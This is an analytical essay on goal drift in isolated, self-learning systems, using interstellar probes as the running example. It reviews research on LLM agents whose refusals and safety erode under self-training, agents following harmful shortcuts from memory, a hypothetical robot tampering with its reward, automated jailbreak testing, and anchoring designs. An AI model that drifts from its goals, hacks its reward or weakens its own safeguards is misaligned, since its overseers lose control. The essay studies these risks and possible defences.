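# Keeping the goals of isolated autonomous systems from drifting: anchoring designs and their costs

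## What is goal drift, and what does isolation change?

Goal drift is a lasting change in what an autonomous system in effect pursues, away from the goals its makers gave it at launch (its founding goals) and without their authorisation. Designers of an isolated system have to build in correction beforehand, because people can't watch the system for odd behaviour and correct it once it is out of reach. An anchor is any fixed reference or procedure that holds the system to its founding goals or brings it back to them.

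The usual example of a machine beyond reach is the self-replicating interstellar probe, a spacecraft that flies to another star, mines the asteroids or moons there, and builds a copy of itself that flies on. Nobody has built one, but engineers have worked on the idea for decades. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the first quantitative design, which Freitas drew up in 1979 and 1980. Its payload was a 443-ton package of factory machinery that would take 53.7 years to double itself.

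A probe of this kind might leave home with three instructions: map planetary systems, build one successor in each, and disturb no living world. Once the successor is ready, it and its parent leave for different stars, and both repeat the work. These short instructions can conflict, because the best ore in a system may lie on the one moon that has life.

Many changes in this probe's behaviour would not count as drift. Suppose it arrives planning to mine a large icy moon, detects complex organic chemistry in the vapour venting from the ice, and moves its factory to a barren asteroid. This changes its plan under the same goals, as the makers would have wanted. If it detects the same chemistry but mines the moon anyway, because surveys for life now count for very little in its planning, its goals have drifted. It has lost the third goal, even if the map is still excellent and the successor leaves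 on time. A broken spectrometer that misses the chemistry is a fault, and a new instruction from the makers is an authorised change, so neither is drift.

A rough test for goal drift is to give the new facts to the launch version of the software and see whether it would make the same change. However, that version may lack the background needed to interpret the facts, and whoever supplies that background may bias the result.

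### How the worry arose

The worry about goal drift began as a worry about mutation. Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib as the first to propose self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and in the passage they quote, he already asks, "What if they start to mutate?"

Goal drift became a public dispute through a debate about whether extraterrestrials exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued in "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" that any advanced civilisation could build self-replicating probes, which would fill the Galaxy in a time much shorter than its age. Since astronomers see no probes, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. The paper led to a spirited exchange in *Physics Today*, and people still argue about it, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) notes. In 1982 some of the magazine's readers wrote that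 machines are not immutable. According to Science Frontiers' summary of their letters, space radiation might alter a probe's programs and memories and so change its objectives.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman gave the objection its best-known form in 1983, when they replied to Tipler that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes because a mutated one might endanger everybody, including its makers. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes the mutation Sagan and Newman had in mind as one that would both enable and motivate a probe to wipe out the homeworld or break every limit on its own reproduction. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, raise the same fear, writing that a mutated probe "may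 no longer possess the same goals" as a healthy one and might destroy what its makers sent it to find.

The mechanism is copying error, a difference between a stored or copied file and its original. In the example probe, a few damaged bits might turn "one successor" into "successors". Tipler had acknowledged this danger in his original paper, but argued that designers, unlike evolution, can make a machine reject its own faulty copies. Wiley compares the risk with that of cancer in humans. Visiting every star in the Galaxy takes roughly 100 billion replications, while a human body's cells divide some 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, and many people never have a malignancy. By this count, the risk of one cancerous probe in the Galaxy is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

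Nicholson and Forgan reject the comparison because a single probe would contain complex software and a great many parts that each correspond to a cell. They seem right about that. But the engineering case against mutation does not depend on the number of cells, since ordinary computers already copy enormous quantities of data with hardly any uncorrected errors. Nicholson and Forgan themselves doubt that fear of mutation would stop every civilisation from building probes.

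Wiley also replies that a probe, which he assumes has an intellect at least equal to a human's, would easily recognise a dangerously abnormal offspring. He argues that if nobody can imagine the cancer scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, nobody should fear it from probes. This argument has some force against runaway replication, but much less against goal drift. After thousands of years away from home, a line of wise humans could easily come to want things that the people who sent them did not want, and no mutation would be needed to explain the change.

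### Drift while every program runs correctly

Exact copying guarantees identical behaviour only in a machine that does not learn. Nicholson and Forgan's simulation is such a case. Every new probe in it is a perfect copy of its parent, and they infer that it will behave in exactly the same way. The inference holds because their probes follow one fixed rule for choosing the next star. (The fleet still surprised them. Probes with identical rules got in each other's way, and the last few stars took far longer to reach than they needed to. That is a failure of performance, though, since the rule never changed.)

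A working probe would almost certainly be more complex. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that it would need full autonomy and a high degree of onboard intelligence, and that adapting to unfamiliar star systems implies a capacity to learn or evolve. The part that acts, learns and remembers is here called the operational layer. After a century, it will differ from what it was at launch, even if no file has been corrupted.

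Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) analyses whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years. It argues that digital error correction could preserve a statement of values without loss, but a system that pursues those values must also learn facts and update its rules of thumb, and this learning might change its values. Whether it does depends on how the system holds its goals. If the system has an explicit utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number which an idealised agent tries to maximise, and that function is cleanly separate from everything else, the system might learn anything without its values shifting. Humans seem to work differently, with values spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If advanced AI resembles humans in this, Forethought sees little reason to be confident that new experience would never shift the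 AI's values. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Forethought says it is unclear how serious the problem would be.

The example probe could drift in at least four ways with no copying error anywhere.

Learning is the most obvious cause of drift. The operational layer adjusts its habits according to how soon each successor departs. Surveys for life take years and find nothing in the first nine star systems, so the layer shortens them a little each time, without making any computing errors. By the twentieth system, the survey is only a brief look.

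A system's concepts can also change while the wording of its goal stays the same. Suppose the probe's instruction is "disturb no living world". If, after a hundred planets, the probe has come to classify slow chemistry in a buried ocean as geology rather than life, the instruction forbids less than it did before.

Accumulated memory can have this effect even if the learned parameters stay frozen. After long analysis, the probe classes a doubtful moon as barren and records its reasons. It then classes each new doubtful moon by analogy with the previous one, until it classes as barren a moon that its original reasoning would have protected. A fresh copy with an empty log would object. Forethought lists strong disagreement with a less-informed version of the same system among the signs that something may have gone wrong, although the longer-running version may simply know more.

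Drift can also come from deliberate self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, parameters, goals or means of learning. The probe might rewrite its planner to save power and leave out a check that kept mining machines off inhabited moons, because that check had never triggered. David Eubanks invented a starker case in a 2012 essay that a reader reproduced on Centauri Dreams. A mining robot with an internal reward for ore keeps upgrading itself until it discovers that it can write values directly into its reward mechanism and register ore it never dug.

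Ellery considers this last route decisive. He writes that a replicator would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs to exceed its programming and replicate uncontrollably, and he thinks designers could restrict those abilities fairly easily. One of his remedies is to make the controller read-only so that it cannot learn. But he also wants the probe to adapt to strange environments by learning. Both demands can be met only if they apply to different parts of the machine, and someone has to specify which parts. Ellery acknowledges this tension in a later paper, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), where he says that the probe cannot function without a sufficiently capable AI, and that this AI needs constraints on its wider capacity to do harm.

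### What isolation takes away

A system is isolated when it receives no new information about what its makers want. It can still observe the world and use what it observes to correct its factual beliefs. If the probe miscalculates an orbit, for example, it will miss the planet, and its telescopes and instruments can detect the miss.

The probe's reading of "living" gets no such correction. If it found a mat of mineral crystals that grow, divide, and pass their defects on to the next layer, it could study the mat for a hundred years and learn more about it than any human ever will. But whether the makers would have called the mat alive is a fact about the makers, and all the probe's evidence about them was loaded before launch. It might learn more by rereading that evidence, but it can't collect any more.

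Isolation increases with distance. Light takes about 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, so a question and its answer take about eight and a half. Ellery assumes that the first journeys will last a century at a tenth of the speed of light, which would take a probe ten light-years away, where an exchange takes twenty years. At that speed, a probe covers the distance from the Earth to the Moon in thirteen seconds. Avoiding a collision takes seconds and choosing a landing site perhaps days, so the probe can't consult its makers in time for decisions like these.

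A probe can consult its makers on slower decisions if it is close enough to them. Freitas's factory needs 53.7 years to double, which is long enough for a probe at Proxima to ask its makers six questions in turn and receive all the answers. At about 27 light-years, a single exchange takes as long as the doubling. Ellery expects replication to take only a few years, which would make even the nearest star too far away for consultation in that time. Probes also have trouble consulting each other, because the delay between them grows as they spread out. Nicholson and Forgan gave every probe in their simulation instant knowledge of all the others, and called this unrealistic for that reason.

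Ellery is not very worried about this, because the makers could broadcast new designs for the probes to install. A probe that receives an update and can tell that it is genuine is not isolated on the points the update covers. But an update sent in response to a probe's report arrives out of date by the full time of the exchange. Ellery also notes that the probes would go on spreading after the civilisation that sent them had disappeared. From then on, they would be completely isolated.

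Any of the four kinds of drift could also happen to a machine in a laboratory. But unlike the isolated probe, that machine has someone nearby who might notice the shortened surveys and who can say what the word "living" was supposed to cover.

### Four proposals for an anchor

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a long-lived institution run by AI could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. The institution would reset its systems to a well-tested state, re-test them often, and put hard questions to many copies at once. That judgement concerns an institution with ample resources and many AI systems to check one another, whereas a single probe has only the computers it carries. Forethought's most extreme safeguard is to halt technological progress altogether, so that no situation arises that the original values don't cover. A probe cannot use this safeguard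 because its whole task is to visit unfamiliar places.

The designs that might suit a probe come down to four:

- A reference specification is a stored statement of the founding goals that the probe may read but never change, and it guards against the loss or rewriting of the goals themselves.
- A frozen seed is the original design and initial software from which the probe builds every successor, while only the operational layer learns, so that habits picked up in one generation do not pass into the next.
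- Periodic self-audit compares the probe's present goals and conduct with the reference specification, and can trigger a reset of the operational layer to an earlier, trusted state, in order to catch the slow changes that learning and memory produce within one probe's life.
- Limits on self-modification bar the probe from some or all changes to its own code, goals and means of learning, and they guard against a redesign that discards a safeguard, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

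## Must a system that learns without outside correction lose its starting goals?

If every isolated system that learns had to drift, an anchor could at best slow the drift. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about societies of AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more. They argue that no such society can combine continuous self-evolution (the agents keep training on their own activity), complete isolation (nobody supplies data or corrections) and safety invariance (the agents stay as well aligned with human values as they were at the start). They call this the self-evolution trilemma.

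The example probe seems to need all three properties. It has to learn, it has to do so in isolation, and its makers want it to obey the instruction not to disturb any living world as strictly at the hundredth star as at the first.

### How the proof works

The proof treats an agent as a probability distribution over its possible outputs. It represents safety as another distribution over the same outputs, R, which gives each output the probability it should have by human standards. Nearly all of R's probability falls on a set of safe outputs. The analysis uses R only as a standard for comparison. Nobody can write R down, and the agents don't store it.

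Wang and colleagues measure how far the agents' distribution in round t, Pₜ, has moved from R with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions:

D(R ‖ Pₜ) = Σ R(z) · log [ R(z) / Pₜ(z) ]

The sum runs over all outputs z. It is large when the agents rarely produce outputs that are likely under R. Suppose a probe at a doubtful moon can either leave it alone, which has a probability of 99% under R, or mine it, which has a probability of 1%. The divergence is about 0.02 if the probe leaves such moons alone 95% of the time, and about 0.46 if it does so only 60% of the time.

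In each round of learning, the agents together produce a batch of N outputs, which they may filter by any rule that depends only on their current state. Every agent then adjusts its parameters to make that batch as probable as possible, using no other data.

The isolation condition is that the agents' next state, given their current state, does not depend on R. Human standards shaped the agents before the first round and can influence them afterwards only through what the agents already contain. This matches the probe's situation. Writing S for the joint state of the agents and D for a batch, the whole process forms a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it:

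R → S₀ → D₁ → S₁ → D₂ → S₂ → …

A theorem called the data processing inequality applies to any such chain. It rules out recovering information about a source by further processing once an earlier step has lost it. Here it gives

I(R; Sₜ₊₁) ≤ I(R; Sₜ)

where I is mutual information, the amount that someone could learn about R by examining the state.

Wang and colleagues add an argument about sampling to explain how safe behaviour would disappear, because the inequality does not describe this. A behaviour with probability p is missing from a batch of N outputs with probability (1 − p)^N. If one output in 10,000 shows the behaviour, a batch of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. If the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, that chance rises to 90%.

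Training does not directly reinforce a behaviour that is missing from the batch. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything close to it appears in a batch, its expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. If that fraction were 10%, a behaviour missing from twenty batches in a row would keep about 12% of its original probability, making it even less likely to appear in later batches. The lost probability may go to unsafe outputs or concentrate on a few safe ones, and both increase the divergence from R.

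### Where the proof falls short of the claim

Wang and colleagues formally conclude that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety once training has concentrated on a narrow range of outputs and some safe behaviours have become so rare that training can miss them. This is weaker than the impossibility they claim, and they do not prove that training must reach that stage.

The data processing inequality can't close this gap. It rules out any increase in information about R, but it allows the amount to stay the same, and the proof never takes up that case. A system that stopped changing would meet it trivially, at the cost of no longer learning. The interesting candidate is a system that goes on learning while it keeps an untouched copy of its first state. Its full state in round t is then the pair (S₀, Sₜ), and the information in that pair is

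I(R; S₀, Sₜ) = I(R; S₀) + I(R; Sₜ | S₀) = I(R; S₀)

The term I(R; Sₜ | S₀) is the information about R that the changed part, Sₜ, adds once S₀ is known. It is zero under isolation, because everything in Sₜ that bears on R came through S₀. So as long as the stored copy of S₀ survives, the system meets the equality case in every round, however much the rest of it changes. The system also remains isolated by the paper's definition, because the copy is part of its current state.

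This defeats the argument from lost information, but it doesn't show that the system behaves well. Mutual information measures what someone could recover from the state and takes no account of how the system acts. A probe might carry a perfect copy of its launch software for a million years and never run it. It might even hold a complete record of its makers' wishes and do the reverse of each one, in which case the information would be intact and the divergence from R enormous. The inequality doesn't prevent the divergence from shrinking in isolation either, for example by luck. (There is a technical wrinkle as well. Mutual information with a fixed quantity is always zero, so the inequality has content only if R is uncertain, as one of several standards that humans might have held. The paper defines R as a single distribution.)

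An intact copy can do more if the system uses it in training. Suppose the copy supplies a tenth of every batch of 10,000 outputs and the filter lets its contributions through. If the copy shows a behaviour once in 100 outputs, it will contribute about ten examples of that behaviour to each batch. The chance that a batch contains none is below one in 20,000, however much the other agents have changed. A behaviour that the copy shows once in a million outputs would still be missing from most batches, but the system could present the rare case to the copy directly. This design breaks the paper's rule that every agent retrains in every round, but the system as a whole still learns in isolation.

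Wang and colleagues suggest a remedy close to this design, in which the agents are periodically compared with the original base model and partly reset if they have moved too far. This procedure needs no outside input, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that an isolated system cannot stay safe.

The assumption that agents retrain only on their own output matters just as much, and it wouldn't hold for a probe, which would learn largely from orbits, ores and broken drill bits. The information inequality still holds, because the probe can't learn anything new from rocks about what its makers wanted. The sampling argument would have to change, since the world supplies cases even if the probe's own outputs have narrowed. But that offers little protection to the third goal, the instruction to leave living worlds alone. If life is rare, the probe might go thousands of years without meeting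 a case where that instruction makes any difference, and the habit could fade much as an unsampled output does.

How fast an unpractised behaviour fades depends on how far training generalises. If a network treats refusing one harmful request as much like refusing any other, almost every batch will contain something similar to each refusal, and the assumption that unpractised behaviours fade will rarely apply. If its caution about moons is a separate habit with few similar behaviours, the assumption matters much more. The proof doesn't specify how similar two behaviours must be for practising one to preserve the other, so experiments would have to determine this.

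The proof's definition of safety is also stricter than the ordinary one. A probe that came to leave every moon alone, including barren ones, would diverge from R because it had concentrated on one safe option. Under the proof's definition it would be less safe, though most people would just call it less useful.

Wang and colleagues also compare safety to an ordered state in thermodynamics, which decays in a closed system unless energy comes in from outside, but the comparison adds little. Some of the failures they describe, such as an agent repeating one sentence, have less entropy than ordinary conversation, and one of their remedies makes the agents' outputs more random. A computer with its own power supply can also keep a file intact by correcting errors as they occur.

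### Experiments on two closed systems, and the Moltbook cases

To measure the decline, Wang and colleagues ran two small closed systems for 20 rounds each, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. One system used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. A questioner agent wrote problems, a solver agent trained on them, and the system used the solver's results to update the questioner. In the other, one agent in each round discussed a topic with all the others, and a memory module stored a summary for later use.

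The researchers tested the agents in two ways every round. They attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method that searches for strings of characters that get a model to comply. They then rated the answers for harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They also gave the agents TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model picks true answers over false ones.

Under reinforcement learning, the harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more and more often, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The memory-based system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster, possibly because errors in the summaries carried over from one agent to the next.

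These results are consistent with the theory but don't test its central claim. The experiment compared two ways of learning in isolation. It included no system that received outside corrections and none that kept a copy of its first state, so the results don't show that isolation caused the decline. The attack was also already getting seriously harmful answers at the start, when the harm score was 3.6, so the results show unsafe agents getting somewhat worse rather than a safe system becoming unsafe.

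The paper takes its title from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Wang and colleagues collected cases from it that they take as signs of decay in a closed society. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote scriptures. In another, agents added details to a thread on destroying human civilisation, and some called it a hypothetical exercise. In a third, an agent proposed replacing English with a compact code of 256 symbols, and others took up the idea and suggested improvements.

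Moltbook was not closed, however, because people set up the agents there and could tell them what to post. Wang and colleagues attribute the opening post of one case, a call for AIs to go on strike and overthrow humanity, to a user. They also chose the cases for their content, and did not measure how the same agents behaved before they joined or how often agents objected to such posts. The agents that invented a lobster religion may only have been role-playing. In the case presented as collusion to leak passwords, the replying agents sensibly told the poster to replace the exposed key at once. The cases do show that agents readily continue whatever a thread has started, but they can't show that a society of agents loses its values when cut off from people, since people could still direct these agents.

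### Drift in other agents without an anchor

Closed training loops can also damage the skill they are meant to improve. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems that it wrote and answered itself. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 of 15 and later declined. The researchers measured the novelty of each round's data by fitting a small model to the previous round's data and checking how badly it predicted the new data. Novelty reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. An isolated system could calculate this measure without help. However, the researchers' rule is to stop training when novelty runs out, so the system would keep its skill by ending its continuous self-training.

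The decline in safety is clearer in work that starts from well-behaved models. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, took three small models that refused between 96% and 99% of harmful requests and let them improve their own reasoning for 500 training steps, using either of two published methods. Nothing in the training encouraged harmful answers, but refusals fell to between 70% and 75%, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested two models that set themselves coding tasks and learned from solving them. The share of safe responses, measured every ten steps, also trended steadily downwards over 200 steps.

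Liu and colleagues also ran the comparison that is missing from the trilemma paper. Before training, they stored the starting model's internal activations on a set of reference inputs, keeping only the features they had found to drive refusals, less than 2% of the total. During training, they penalised any departure from the stored values. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty, including in longer runs of up to 5,000 steps.

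During that training, the model kept learning without any new information about human wishes, and one measure of its safety barely changed. This is good evidence that learning without outside correction does not always erode a system's starting goals, and that a stored initial state can hold behaviour in place. But the evidence covers only refusals, and people had chosen in advance which behaviour to protect, using 1,429 harmful prompts. The protected models also refused up to 18% of harmless requests, and the paper gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, so the exact trade-off is hard to judge.

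A system can become less safe without any change to its parameters. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent repair software for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. Although this work was unrelated to harmful code, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it had its notes in view. The share of attacks that succeeded rose by less, but still substantially, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused ended in a successful attack.

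The researchers also gave leading models records of past jobs in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of the test cases, the models took the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or the business. A medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had scored well before. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the test shows how easily such records can mislead an agent but is weaker evidence of how often agents build them up on their own.

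In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that worked as personal assistants for a fictional user and could revise their own standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but never on whether they had completed it safely. The researchers then switched off further changes and compared each agent with a twin that had never changed. The changed agents completed more tasks than their twins (47.2% against 35.7%), but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none.

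The unchanged twins had zero failures in the reported cases because Das and colleagues searched for cases in which the changed agent failed and its twin did not. The figures therefore show that such failures occur, but not how common they are. Over all the cases tried during the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 (24%). Even this gap probably overstates the usual effect, since the search kept rewriting tasks to produce such failures. The individual changes are still informative. For example, one agent wrote itself a tool that hid private details only if the caller requested it, whereas hiding them had previously been the default.

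An agent can drift from its goal during a long task even if it makes no lasting changes to itself. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a test for this, using records of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and reported some drift in every agent evaluated. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a stock portfolio with a written instruction to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted, while the others showed only minor fluctuations.

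Several newer models that had resisted the direct pressure continued the drift when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its goal. They had the same written goal and the record of the previous 30 steps. Some identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. In a harder version, the agents had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to seeking profit. Many put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old green ones. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may do better.

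In this last experiment, the agents could read the full instruction to maximise profit the whole time, yet they still followed their predecessors' example over it. A probe that inherits its parent's log might likewise continue the parent's habits, even with a perfect copy of the founding goals.

### From language models to an isolated machine

The mismatch between what the feedback measures and what the makers wanted seems the mechanism most likely to carry over. The assistants in the test by Das and colleagues got feedback on whether they had finished a job, but never on whether they had done it safely. The example probe has the same problem, since it will never find out that a survey for life was too short. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats adaptation itself as a source of changes in safety. This evidence supports that view, whether a system stores what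 it learns in parameters, notes or tools.

The measured rates of decline probably don't apply to a probe. Most of these experiments count refusals of harmful requests, such as requests for malicious code, which a probe won't receive. Developers also add refusal to a language model late in its training, and later training disturbs it easily. Learning might not affect a probe's founding goals at all if they were stored in the separate utility function that Forethought considered, but nobody knows whether a capable machine can be built that way. The experiments suggest that designers shouldn't expect that separation from a language model whose goals and skills share the same parameters.

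The timescales also differ, since the longest of these training runs lasted 5,000 steps and a line of probes might learn for millions of years. Small losses in each round could add up to a total loss, or the decline could level off, as refusals did at 70% to 75% in the unprotected models. No data support either guess. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that outside supervision by a separate language model during training can also reduce the decline, but a probe would have to carry its supervisor with it.

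An untouched original has its own limit, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered with much simpler software in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models repeatedly rewrite small permission-checking programs to make them more efficient. The original program checked permission before every protected action. A typical rewrite saved the answer and reused it until a version number changed, and it passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let permission lapse without changing that number. Of 24 programs improved by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 now acted without permission. Every frozen original was still correct because it had never relied on a saved answer. Programs rewritten by Qwen3 Coder also stayed correct, so improvement does not always introduce this weakness.

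Under a different rule change, however, every stored program failed, and the system had to pause until a language model wrote one that passed. In both cases the researchers supplied the new rules and the tests that exposed the failures. A probe that meets the mat of mineral crystals gets neither new rules nor tests. It can consult its launch copy, but if its makers never decided whether such a thing counts as alive, the copy doesn't contain the answer, and here the data processing inequality applies in full.

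## Can a founding goal be stored unchanged for the whole mission?

A stored copy of the founding goals helps a probe only while it stays unchanged, and a line of probes might need it for millions of years. No single piece of hardware will preserve it that long. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory chips, charge leaks out of storage cells, and eventually the chips stop working. But the copy can outlast all the hardware that holds it if the probe repairs damage faster than new damage builds up.

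### Copies, votes and repairs

The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose the example probe stores its three instructions in three places, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going bad in any month. At the end of the month, the probe compares the copies and rewrites any that disagrees with the other two. This fails only if at least two copies go bad in the same month. If p is the chance that one copy does, the chance of failure is

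3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

or about 3 in 100 million. With five copies, three have to go bad together, and the chance drops to about 1 in 100 billion.

| Copies | Chance of failure in one month | Chance of failure within a million months, with monthly repair | Chance that most copies are bad after 10,000 months without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Near certainty (no second copy to repair from) | 63% |
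| 3 | 3 in 100 million | 3% | 69% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.001% | 74% |

Most of the benefit comes from the repairs. Without them, each copy is more likely to be bad than good after 10,000 months (about 830 years). A vote then does worse than a single copy, and adding copies makes the vote even worse.

The example is pessimistic in one way, since it treats any damage to a copy as the loss of the whole copy. Two copies are seldom damaged in the same place, so a real system would take the majority value of each bit separately. Suppose each bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping in a day, and the probe repairs its memory daily. After a billion years, a one-gigabyte specification stored in three copies would probably have at least one wrong bit. With five copies, the chance of any error would be about 3 in 100 billion.

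The formula for three copies appears in lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He also worked out what happens to a single memory cell that nothing repairs. If the cell flips with probability ε in each cycle, the chance that it is still right after s cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

With ε at 1 in 10,000, that chance is 57% after 10,000 cycles. It keeps falling towards one half, where the cell's content is independent of its original content.

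An error-correcting code provides redundancy with less storage than whole copies. It adds a few check bits to each block of data, and each check bit records whether a selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The selections overlap so that each possible single-bit error makes a different combination of checks fail, which identifies the bit to flip back. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, and can correct one error in a block and detect two. Forethought cites a more general result, the noisy channel theorem. Under certain assumptions, it guarantees that long messages can have as small a chance of error as the designer likes, using a small constant multiple of the original storage.

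Data protected by an error-correcting code also needs repair, because the code fails if one block collects too many errors. Computers therefore read through their memory at intervals, correct each block and write it back, which engineers call scrubbing. This matters most for the probe's third instruction, to disturb no living world, because the probe might not need it for thousands of years. Until then, damage to it would not cause the immediate malfunction that, Forethought argues, usually makes serious damage noticeable. Scrubbing would still find the damage, because it covers every block whether or not anything uses it.

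A checksum, a short number calculated from a whole file, can catch damage that an error-correcting code has missed or wrongly repaired. A randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching a good 256-bit checksum. The checksum can't repair the file, but if the probe builds a successor only when the specification matches, nearly every storage failure will end in a halt, which is safer than a successor with altered goals.

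Checksums don't protect against deliberate changes, since whatever rewrites the file can also recalculate the checksum. A digital signature is harder to forge. The makers create it with a secret key that they keep at home, and the probe carries only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. To pass off an edited specification as the original, the operational layer would have to replace the public key, skip the check, or work out the secret key, which it might have a million years to do.

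Read-only memory makes editing harder still, because no program running on the machine can overwrite it. But a self-replicating probe has to make new memory for each successor. While the parent is writing that memory, the specification is as easy to alter as any other file, and a change made then would pass to every later generation.

### How spacecraft protect their software

Spacecraft already combine many of these methods. The main computer typically starts from a small boot program in protected memory. The boot program checks the flight software against a checksum and loads a second copy if the first fails. Error-correcting codes and scrubbing protect the working memory, a timer restarts the computer if its software hangs, and many craft carry a complete spare computer. If a serious fault remains, the craft enters safe mode, where it keeps its power and temperature steady, tries to stay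 in contact with Earth, and waits for instructions.

An isolated probe could wait in safe mode forever, because nobody would send it instructions. Real missions have needed engineers on Earth to recover from memory faults. In 2013, after memory corruption in one of the Curiosity rover's two main computers, engineers commanded the rover to switch to the other. In November 2023, the probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to a failed chip that had made about 3% of one computer's memory unusable. No free stretch of memory was large enough for the lost code, so they split the code into pieces, stored these in different places and adjusted them to work together. An isolated probe would have to diagnose and repair such faults itself, using software that can rewrite other software.

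### Where redundancy stops helping

Voting works because independent faults rarely coincide. If faults may be dependent, von Neumann's upper bound on the chance of a wrong vote is the sum of the chances that each of the three inputs is wrong, plus the chance that the voter fails. Voting is then not guaranteed to be more reliable than a single input. He called dependent faults the more realistic assumption, but assumed independence in his calculations because it was simpler.

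Even very rare shared faults can outweigh all other faults. Suppose that once in a billion months, on average, an event ruins every copy in the example at once. The chance of such an event over a million months is 0.1%, a hundred times the figure for five copies with repair, and adding more copies would not reduce it.

Forethought accepts that large accidents break the assumption of independence. If a meteor hits a computer, no code can save the data inside. Forethought proposes keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost or damaged. An institution on Earth can spread its copies across continents, but a probe can store them only inside its own hull, and the nearest other probe may be light-years away.

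The dangerous faults are those that corrupt every copy of the goal specification but leave the probe running. A meteor strike that wrecks the probe wouldn't cause goal drift, because the probe would no longer pursue any goal. A flaw in the repair routine could, if the routine misread the specification and wrote the same error over every copy. Designers could reduce this risk by repairing one copy at a time and storing another where the routine cannot overwrite it.

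The probe also has to replace its hardware. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, lists some of the ways machines decay in flight. Radiation damages crystals, atoms diffuse through solder joints, and tin and zinc grow fine whiskers. He notes that there are essentially no data on machine longevity beyond the roughly 50 years of Voyager, which survives on redundancy and with instruments switched off. Ellery assumes that a first voyage takes a century, and Marinko has in mind tens of thousands of years.

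The repair equipment ages as well. A probe that keeps moving its specification onto fresh memory must carry spare chips or make new ones, and Marinko counts semiconductors among the hardest components for a replicator to produce. He says the 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicator could make 90 to 96% of its own parts and would get the rest from home. A short specification could be stored on something more durable, such as an engraved metal plate, but the computer that reads the plate would still need chips.

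The circuit that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine whose output passes through a single final component can't be more reliable than that component. If the voting circuit in the example errs once in 10,000 uses, its result will be wrong at least that often, however many copies it compares. In a long calculation, votes feed into further votes, and three-way voting keeps errors from building up only if each voter errs less than one time in six. With voters that err 1% of the time, the error rate can settle at about 1.03%.

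He got around this limit by avoiding a single final component. Each signal travels on a bundle of many lines, and the machine treats the bundle as "on" if nearly all its lines are on and "off" if nearly all are off. With enough lines, a bundle can be far more reliable than any of the parts that produce it.

The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) likewise holds that information stored anywhere during a computation decays unless the machine actively maintains it. A reliable computer built entirely from unreliable parts must therefore do a lot of work in parallel. He notes in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (1989) that serial computers must exempt some part of the device from faults.

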